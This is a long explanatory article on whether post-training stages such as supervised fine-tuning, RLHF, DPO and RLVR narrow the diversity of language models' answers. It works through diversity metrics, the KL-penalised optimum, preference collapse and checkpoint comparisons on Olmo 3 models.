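# Does RLHF and refusal training make language models generic, and is anything lost?

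## How chat models are trained, and what could be lost

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Each begins as a base model, which its developer has trained only to predict text. All the later training that turns the base model into an assistant is called post-training. Its best-known part is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Many users and researchers find that assistants write alike, in an orderly, cautious and slightly clinical style. Some add that the base model could do things that the assistant no longer can, though this is much harder to establish than the similarity in style.

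### From text predictor to assistant

During pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that did come next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the quantity to minimise as the average of $-\log \pi(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ over the corpus, where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the next token. Minimising this average moves the model's distribution over texts closer to that of the corpus, which includes quarrels, adverts and bad poems.

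This objective does not reward helping anyone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, an internet gambling act and a convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same prompt in two sentences that give the president's name and the dates of his terms. Given a question such as "How can I improve my sleep quality?", a base model might continue with an answer, more questions from a forum, or an advert for mattresses.

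Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows that choice. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model, still by next-token prediction, to reproduce the answers. The model now answers the sleep question, perhaps with the single sentence that Lambert gives as typical of an early model, which advises keeping regular hours, avoiding late caffeine, and keeping the bedroom dark and quiet. The developer's taste already shapes the model at this stage, before anyone has compared two answers. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a deliberately uniform tone, and many of these begin by acknowledging the question. Other developers use answers generated by other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes an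 open reasoning model whose SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, all from two teacher models.

Preference training usually comes next. Chaudhari and colleagues use humour as an example of why it is needed, since nobody can write down a formula for a funny reply, but people can say which of two replies is funnier. In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model to many such choices and then trains the chat model to score well on it, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. After preference training, the model may answer the sleep question with a stated goal, a numbered list of quick wins, a list of daily habits, a rule of thumb and a suggestion to see a clinician. This is roughly Lambert's example of a richer modern answer.

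In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the book, Lambert shows how Tülu 3 70B answers a question about what RLHF is before and after DPO. The SFT version writes four plain paragraphs, while the DPO version writes a much longer answer with numbered points and bold headings. Lambert judges the information in the two similar. He attributes the extra length to training for the average preference of many labelers, because average users often like longer answers.

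Refusal training is any training that teaches a model to decline, redirect or hedge on certain requests. It needs no separate algorithm, since a developer can include written refusals among the SFT examples or reward refusals during preference training. The model would still answer the sleep question normally, but it might respond to a question about how many sleeping pills are dangerous with a refusal or a helpline number. Even a few examples can have a substantial effect. Zhou and colleagues included 13 examples in which the assistant partly or fully declined, and their model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

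The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or a passing test. A program can't grade the sleep answer, so RLVR on sums and tests never scores it, but the training still changes the weights that produce it. Lambert dates the term to the Tülu 3 project of autumn 2024. By his figures, DeepSeek R1, which made the method famous, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. He expects reinforcement learning's share of training compute to keep growing.

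*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole pipeline of this kind. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days of base training and 9 days of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The stages vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, which went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, and of an Olmo 3 variant that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages, and the difference cannot be attributed to RLHF.

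The base model had also been trained on some assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing a chat model with a base like that may understate how much assistant-style text has changed the model.

### Five complaints in one word

"Generic" can mean that a model gives similar answers each time it gets the same prompt, such as ten lists of sleep advice that all start with a fixed bedtime. It can also mean that its answers resemble those of other companies' models, that its tone is impersonal or clinical, that it hedges more, or that its answers are less informative, with fewer specifics and fewer claims that anyone could dispute. A model can have one of these traits without the others. For example, the DPO answer in Lambert's pair is longer and more formatted than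 its predecessor, but he considers the two about equally informative.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern treats several of them as symptoms of mode collapse, in which a model's probability concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on his site, lists the sameness of "ChatGPTese", poems that drift into rhyme and a failure to produce random numbers. Gwern also suggests how one company's model could come to resemble another's without RLHF of its own. Researchers and firms use ChatGPT to write, rate and rewrite training text, so other models pick up its manner from the data. If that is right, a resemblance between two assistants is weak evidence about how either developer handled preference training.

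### Measuring sameness

Researchers usually measure output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Suppose a model gives four pieces of sleep advice: "Go to bed at the same time every night", "Keep a fixed bedtime, weekends included", "Drink no coffee after lunch" and "Avoid caffeine from noon onwards".

Word-overlap measures compare the wording of answers, not their meaning. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number, so a higher score means more variety. Self-BLEU measures how much each answer shares its word sequences with the others, so a lower score means more variety, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains. The four answers have no word in common, so both measures would rate them as almost perfectly diverse, even though a reader would count only two pieces of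 advice.

Embedding measures are meant to capture the differences a reader would notice. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher then averages the distance between embeddings over all pairs of answers. Real distances are graded, but if for simplicity the distance is 0 between two answers with the same advice and 1 otherwise, then four of the six pairs differ and the average is 0.67.

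The average has a weakness that Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out: it loses sensitivity as variety grows. In a large sample spread evenly over two kinds of answer the average distance is 0.5, with four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is about 0.88. Their alternative estimates the effective number of distinct answers. It starts from the table of similarities between all $n$ answers, divides the table by $n$ and takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1 and behave like the shares of the different kinds:

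$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all answers are the same, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. The four sleep answers have two non-zero eigenvalues of one half each, so their score is exactly 2. Replacing one coffee answer with a third bedtime answer lowers the score to about 1.75.

These measures can move in opposite directions on real text. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a lexical score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the wording grew more varied as the stories became more similar in meaning. A claim that diversity fell is therefore incomplete unless it specifies wording, meaning or stance. Stance needs a separate measure, and Karouzos and colleagues use a classifier that detects whether two answers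 contradict each other.

Sample size matters too, since a larger set has more chances to contain something odd. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) controls for this by drawing twenty model samples, each the same size as the human set, and averaging the results. None of these scores measures tone, hedging or how much information an answer contains.

### Changed, harder to reach, or gone

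If a measure shows a drop, or readers agree that an assistant sounds clinical, any of three things may have happened to the model. Its presentation may have changed, meaning that it behaves differently when the prompt asks for no particular style or view but still produces the old behaviour on request. The old behaviour may have become harder to reach, so that a plain request fails but worked examples, many samples or some light retraining bring it out. Or the model may have lost the capacity, meaning that the base model showed the ability and no reasonable prompting, sampling or light retraining restores it.

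Three hypothetical chat models are built from a base model that can write decent free verse. Someone asks each of them ten times for "a poem about the sea", and all thirty poems rhyme. When told to avoid rhyme, the first model writes free verse. The second keeps rhyming until the prompt includes a few unrhymed poems. The third rhymes whatever anyone tries, even after a little retraining on free verse. Only the default has changed in the first model, while free verse is harder to reach in the second and lost in the third. No diversity score computed on the thirty default poems could distinguish these cases. Gwern reports that ChatGPT kept rhyming when people asked it not to. If the report is right, more than the default had changed in that model, but the failed request alone does not show whether free verse was harder to reach or lost.

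A rare behavior can also be mistaken for a lost one. If a model still writes free verse once in a hundred tries, ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and even 300 samples will miss it about one time in twenty. For problems with a right answer, researchers account for this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model answered 56% correctly per attempt and the reasoning model 93%. With sixteen attempts at each problem, every checkpoint reached 94 to 97%. The single-attempt score greatly understated the base model's ability, and an assistant's default poem could similarly understate the range of poems it can write.

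*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring how hard a behaviour is to reach by the length of the shortest program that achieves a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some extra parameters or a compressed set of training examples. In the experiments, pretrained models could already reach strong scores, but their best scores typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by orders of magnitude. The same measure should work for behaviour that post-training makes harder to reach, though the experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, which developers want to improve.

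### Who holds what

Zhou and colleagues named the best-known optimistic view the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They propose that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Their evidence was the model trained on 1,000 examples. On 300 prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003 in 65%. Critics replied that chat prompts mostly test style, and *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) examines whether the claim holds on reasoning tasks. The hypothesis also doesn't settle whether post-training removes anything, because it is about how little post-training adds. A model could learn nearly everything in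 pretraining and still lose part of it later.

Gwern thinks post-training harms models' writing. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* he argues that OpenAI deliberately used RLHF to make its chat models boring for commercial reasons, and that writers who dismiss the output are judging the tuning rather than the underlying model. Writers' tests of chat models give only a lower bound on ability, he says, because "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He points to his own GPT-3 fiction from June 2020, which he thinks still reads well, and to how different GPT-4's base model is. These are one experienced reader's comparisons, with no blind judging. Good prose from the base model also shows only that the ability existed before post-training, not whether the chat model's weights still hold it.

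Lambert, a researcher who has worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, also rejects the word "superficial", but in defense of post-training. He agrees that the base model sets most of an assistant's potential and that post-training draws it out. But base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning start to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which he considers more than a change of format. He also objects to the phrase "just style". He argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, which is why a retold story can become a new bestseller, and that a model people find more fun to use is valuable to them. He does not address Gwern by name. He concedes that the average labeler's taste is not every user's and that developers have overdone preference training, citing Alibaba's 2023 report on its first Qwen models, where DPO raised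 human preference scores but lowered benchmark results.

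## What the training objectives predict

Preference training with a KL penalty has an exact solution, so we can calculate how a perfectly trained chat model would distribute probability among a set of acceptable answers. The solution concentrates probability on the answers that score best, often to an extreme degree, but it never reduces an answer's probability to zero. Supervised fine-tuning has a different solution, which can be even narrower.

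### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the answer's reward. RLHF looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model matches the reference and grows as the two move apart. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

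$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. The sum that remains is again a KL divergence, this time between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised. DPO aims at the same optimum.

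Suppose the reference model answers a question about sleep with a numbered list half the time and a plain paragraph the other half, and the reward model scores the list 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, the odds become $e^{5}$, about 148 to 1, in favour of the list. The paragraph keeps about 0.7% of the probability. A user who asks once will almost certainly get a list, but someone who samples 300 answers has about an 87% chance of finding at least one paragraph. Halving β squares the odds, so the result depends heavily on the setting:

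| β | Odds for the list | Share left to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | effectively nothing |

Developers mostly work in the lower half of this table. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common value. At 0.001, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

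A reward for lists is also realistic. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models. The reward model can add to such a bias before the formula amplifies it. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), standard RLHF pipelines magnify subtle artefacts in the preference data.

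Some papers define β the other way round. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) weights the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, and the example's 0.1 would be 10 in its notation. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* uses β for something else, a parameter in the model of how raters choose. Readers therefore need to look up a paper's objective before they can interpret a claim that "raising β reduced diversity".

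### From a majority to near-unanimity

In RLHF the rewards come from people's comparisons, usually through the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $e^{r(y_1)}/(e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)})$, so the reward gap equals the log of the raters' odds. The gap of 0.5 in the example means that only 62% of raters prefer the list. Putting the gap into the formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 a 62–38 preference becomes 99.3–0.7.

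Slocum and colleagues derive this as a result in social choice, the theory of how to combine the preferences of many people. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, its probability in the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. With β between 0.01 and 0.1, the exponent $1/\beta$ is between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the model gives it 99.9999% of the time. They expect the same effect on problem solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, the model may keep trying synthetic methods on a problem that needs coordinates.

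Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. In their example, raters split 51–49 between two answers. With no penalty, the model that maximises reward gives the majority's answer every time. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the formula yields a split of about 60–40 with a β of 0.1 and 98–2 with a β of 0.01.

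Xiao and colleagues show that the effect persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better data would not remove it. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with others of the same general family does not eliminate it, and they point out that the reference model passes on its own bias. They imagine people who prefer apples to oranges 70 to 30 and a model that favours apples 90 to 10. A reference model that already favours apples 80 to 20 would produce almost exactly that 90 to 10 split, even with β at 1.

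Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. The optimal model then matches the reward model's preferences, so a 70–30 split stays 70–30. The version they tested applies only to answers that resemble natural language, to keep out gibberish. The mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (30%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B, but a large mismatch remained in both.

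Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two things that the KL penalty does at once. The penalty equals the cross-entropy with the reference, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference finds improbable, minus the model's own entropy. Standard training applies the same β to both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, $\tau$ (they write α), and the optimum becomes

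$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\, p^{1/\tau}$$

Setting $\tau = \beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. Setting $\tau = 1$ reproduces the raters' shares, apart from the influence of the reference model. The odds change steeply between these settings. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\tau$ at 0.2, an 80–20 preference still becomes about 1,000 to 1.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. With standard DPO, two short stories about a doctor both starred a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. Across three measures of diversity and three of quality, their method always offered a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature, the usual way to make output more random. In separate tests on hard school mathematics with 128 attempts per problem, it beat standard DPO by 10%. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and very high $\tau$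 lowered quality.

Slocum and colleagues themselves also give an argument for amplifying the majority. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset used in their study, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. If four raters out of five pick the clearer explanation and the fifth misclicks, a model that always gives the clearer explanation has learned the right thing. The argument is weaker for a poem or a political question, where the minority may want something else.

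These papers attribute collapse to the KL penalty, but others argue that the penalty prevents it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty "merely opposes". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalised optimum cannot collapse, though the proof counts any probability above zero, even one in 10⁴³, as avoiding collapse. Both positions are consistent with the formula. Any β above zero protects variety better than no penalty does, but the KL penalty protects it poorly compared with an objective that rewards variety separately. With the penalty, a developer can only get more variety by keeping the model closer to the reference and giving up some of what it learned from raters.

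Another defence of RLHF concerns how well it serves people on average. Earlier work had found that, when users disagree, RLHF could fall exponentially short of the best achievable average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* attributes this shortfall to a mismatch between the answers used to collect preferences and the reference model's answers, rather than to a fundamental property of RLHF. This may well be right, but it has little bearing on whether RLHF makes models generic, since a model can satisfy users well on average while giving them all the same answer.

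### When several answers are equally good

In RLVR every correct answer typically earns a reward of 1, so the reward gap between two correct answers is zero and the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the reference model writes one correct proof fifteen times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this kind of training therefore never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one. They show that the same holds if the developer measures the divergence in the opposite direction ("forward KL"), which has a reputation for preserving variety.

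When the rewards differ, β determines whether the trained model favors the more common answer or the one with the higher reward. In one of their simulations, one answer had a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model and a reward of 0.75, while another had a log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1.0. The two should be equally likely after training when β equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, which is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained model did switch from the common answer to the higher-reward one as they lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10. A strong penalty can thus make a model more conventional if the reference model was conventional.

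In practice, training can narrow a model further than the formula implies. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random whole number, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum would keep the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs produced only one number by the end, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum doesn't explain this unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2. Chance is a plausible cause. If a batch happens to contain more 1s, training reinforces 1 more often, which makes it more common in the next batch.

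Their fix changes the reward of every answer above a quality threshold. It adds β times the difference between the log-probability of a chosen good answer and that of the answer being scored, so rare good answers earn more. In the formula, this exactly cancels the reference model's preference and makes all good answers equally likely. With the new reward, many runs produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers.

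The results were more mixed on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts, and a standard reinforcement learning method raised the diversity of wording from 0.41 to 0.50 but lowered the diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, from 0.22 to 0.19. Their own method raised the diversity of wording further, to between 0.54 and 0.57, and its better version increased the number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.0 to 4.6. But the embedding score stayed at 0.19, below the untrained model's 0.22.

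### A taste for familiar text

If raters were truly indifferent between several good jokes, the formula would leave the jokes in their original proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters are not indifferent, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. They use the log-probability of an answer under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

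$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term that does not affect the result. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does its job and α is the strength of the bias. Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the new term into $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

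Suppose a base model produces four equally good coffee jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time. If α is twice β, the power is 3, so the shares are cubed and rescaled to 64, 27, 8 and 1%. The fourth joke becomes ten times rarer even if no rater dislikes it. A bias of this kind would affect creative writing most, because many answers are about equally good and raters' preferences then depend on familiarity.

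To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42 to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

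The regression's coefficient of 0.57 has to be converted before it goes into the formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so the corresponding α is about 0.003. With a β of 0.1, that gives a power of only about 1.03, compared with 6.7 for the unconverted coefficient. The bias can still matter, because the total log-probabilities of two long answers can differ enormously. It is safer to work from the odds. If a reward model learned exactly the 42% advantage, a β of 0.1 would raise 1.42 to the tenth power, so the odds of producing an answer one standard deviation more typical, rather than the less typical one, would rise by a factor of about 33.

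It is less certain that the regression isolates a taste for familiarity. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and length, and text to which a base model assigns a high probability may also be easier to follow. In the paper's other, weaker check, five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This comparison did not control for quality, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets. *Sample What You Say* (2026) still lists typicality bias as a proposed cause of lost diversity, alongside sharpening, in which training concentrates a model on answers it already favoured.

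### Narrowing without a reward

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward or raters, but it can narrow a model just as much. Its loss is lowest when the model gives each answer with the frequency it has in the training data. Dierking and colleagues note that if the data contain only one answer per prompt, as they usually do, the ideal solution gives that answer a probability of one. In practice the model generalises across prompts, so it learns the range of answers in the whole collection. If every poem in the collection rhymes, or two teacher models wrote all the answers, the loss favours a model that writes rhymed poems or sounds like its teachers.

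Unlike the RLHF objective, the supervised fine-tuning objective contains no reference model, so its optimal solution gives zero probability to any answer that never occurs in the data. Real fine-tuning stops long before that point. But the reference model in RLHF is normally the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has made free verse rare, the KL penalty holds the model close to that narrower starting point and does not restore the base model's variety.

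A small dataset can narrow a model even when the source of the data is varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained 10,000 small GPT models on samples of different sizes from an artificial language, to compare each model's diversity with the true diversity of the language. Some models started out concentrated on the most common continuations, roughly as an existing language model might be when fine-tuned on similar text. When trained on little data, these models ended up less diverse than the language, even though no reward was involved. The largest model had only about 28 million parameters, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how much it contributes in a commercial assistant.

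### Why the formula cannot rule out loss

On its own, the RLHF formula suggests that training changes a model's presentation rather than removing capacity. It multiplies every probability by a positive number, so any answer that the reference model could give remains possible. In theory, the change can also be reversed. For example, taking the cube root of the shares 64, 27, 8 and 1 and normalising the results gives back 40, 30, 20 and 10. Raising the sampling temperature is similar, but it acts on one token at a time, and Slocum and colleagues got broken words and stray code from a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4.

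An output with a probability of one in 10⁴³ is practically unavailable, and successive training stages make probabilities that small more likely. If two rounds of preference training each favour lists by 148 to 1, and the second round uses the result of the first as its reference, the odds multiply to about 22,000 to 1. Repeated sampling is then impractical for most purposes. But a user can also change the prompt, and the formula applies separately to each prompt. "Answer in one plain paragraph" starts from different reference probabilities, and raters would presumably reward the answer that complies. Under the formula, a style that has vanished from the default answers can therefore survive intact when a user asks for it.

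That conclusion assumes the model can choose any distribution of answers for one prompt without affecting the others. A real model computes all its answers with the same weights, so an update that makes lists more likely for sleep advice also slightly changes how the model responds to a request for a plain paragraph. The formula doesn't determine whether this change improves the response, worsens it or does neither. When Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of a set of value questions, the preference spread to topics they had left out of training, and the models became worse at arguing the other side when told to.

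## Comparing checkpoints: which training stage narrows the answers

The formulas above show that supervised fine-tuning and preference training can both narrow a model's answers, so researchers cannot tell from theory alone which of them did so in a particular assistant. They try to find out by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves after each stage of training. They give every copy the same prompts and measure how much the answers vary. This works only if they know what each stage involved, and the first well-known claim that RLHF causes sameness failed because that information was missing.

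### A model that never had RLHF

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100. The model gave 97 far more probability than a random choice would. When continuing a story about an argument over machines' rights, it also kept having somebody leave. OpenAI had explained little about the model's training, and janus suspected RLHF. Janus later learned that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

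In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried the same tests on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across four random-number prompts, two of them from the original post, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the tuned models. The researchers also gave the story to davinci, an older model without such tuning. Somebody left in six of its ten continuations, and most of the other four broke down into repetition. One possible explanation they offer is that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's spread close to the base model's, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

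One commenter on the post was not convinced. They had generated poems with both models and found the RLHF model much narrower. It wrote greeting-card verse whatever the request, while text-davinci-002 could change subject and form, and a prompt or a few examples easily moved it off its mediocre default. The commenter also questioned Conjecture's measure, next-token entropy, which can stay high in a model that has many ways to word a story but always ends it with a wedding. The post's author had also tried embeddings, but gave up because they placed similar completions far apart.

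The follow-up removed the original evidence against RLHF, but it didn't show that RLHF leaves a model's poems or stories varied. Its author added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which came out after the post was written, did show lower entropy in an RLHF model on some tasks.

Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They measured per-input diversity (how much the answers to one prompt differ from each other) and across-input diversity (how much the answers to different prompts differ). A model that opens its sleep advice and its tax advice with the same sentence has low across-input diversity, which may be closer to what people mean by "generic". On summarisation, RLHF reduced both kinds, on several measures of wording and meaning. But the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction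 following, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out. So RLHF can narrow a model's answers more than SFT does, but it did not do so on every task in this study.

Karouzos and colleagues cite three other studies that traced the narrowing to different stages: DPO for stories, the reward step for creative tasks, and SFT for reasoning. Each finding could be correct for the models studied, because the studies used different training data and methods.

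### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could compare three training routes from the same base model because the developers of Olmo 3 published checkpoints and training data for each. The Think models are trained to reason at length before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The comparison covered 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three Think checkpoints, three Instruct checkpoints and six RL-Zero models.

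The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from news summaries and school mathematics to stories and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the scores describe only the final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
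|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety during SFT on the 2.3 million examples from two teacher models. The loss was at least 45% on every task and reached 80% on one set of news summaries. The comparison slightly understates the loss because the researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model's embedding distance is about 14% higher.

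The 38% for Instruct is easy to misread because Instruct training started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, rather than from the base model itself. A second round of SFT, on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed most of what this restored. Its effect was largest on a task that asks for the output of a short program, where it alone removed 63% of the base model's variety. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, DPO instead increased variety by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

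How much a stage narrows a model therefore depends on how much variety the earlier stages left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO did little to the Think models because the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what the models already produced, so the updates were small. The same method might have looked much more harmful after gentler fine-tuning. Both routes ended with about a third of the original variety, so broader SFT data affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

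The researchers attribute the different paths to the training data. This is plausible, but the two routes also differ in their starting checkpoint and DPO data, and nobody has trained otherwise identical models on data from two teachers and from ten. Neither route includes RLHF in the strict sense. DPO is the only stage that learns from preferences, and it accounts for 4 percentage points of the loss in Think and 23 in Instruct. Someone who blamed RLHF for the sameness of Olmo 3 would have the wrong method and would overlook the largest loss in both routes.

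The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence in favour of reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of these models had hardly improved, and a model that has changed little will naturally keep its variety. Although they had no KL penalty to hold them near the base model, they answered 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, five of the six solved between 1 and 3%, and the base model solved 1.6%.

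The sixth RL-Zero model, which was trained longer on code, solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and its answers were as varied overall as the base model's (an embedding distance of 0.44, compared with 0.41). A large gain in accuracy therefore does not have to reduce variety, at least on this task. Variety also seems to depend on the reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

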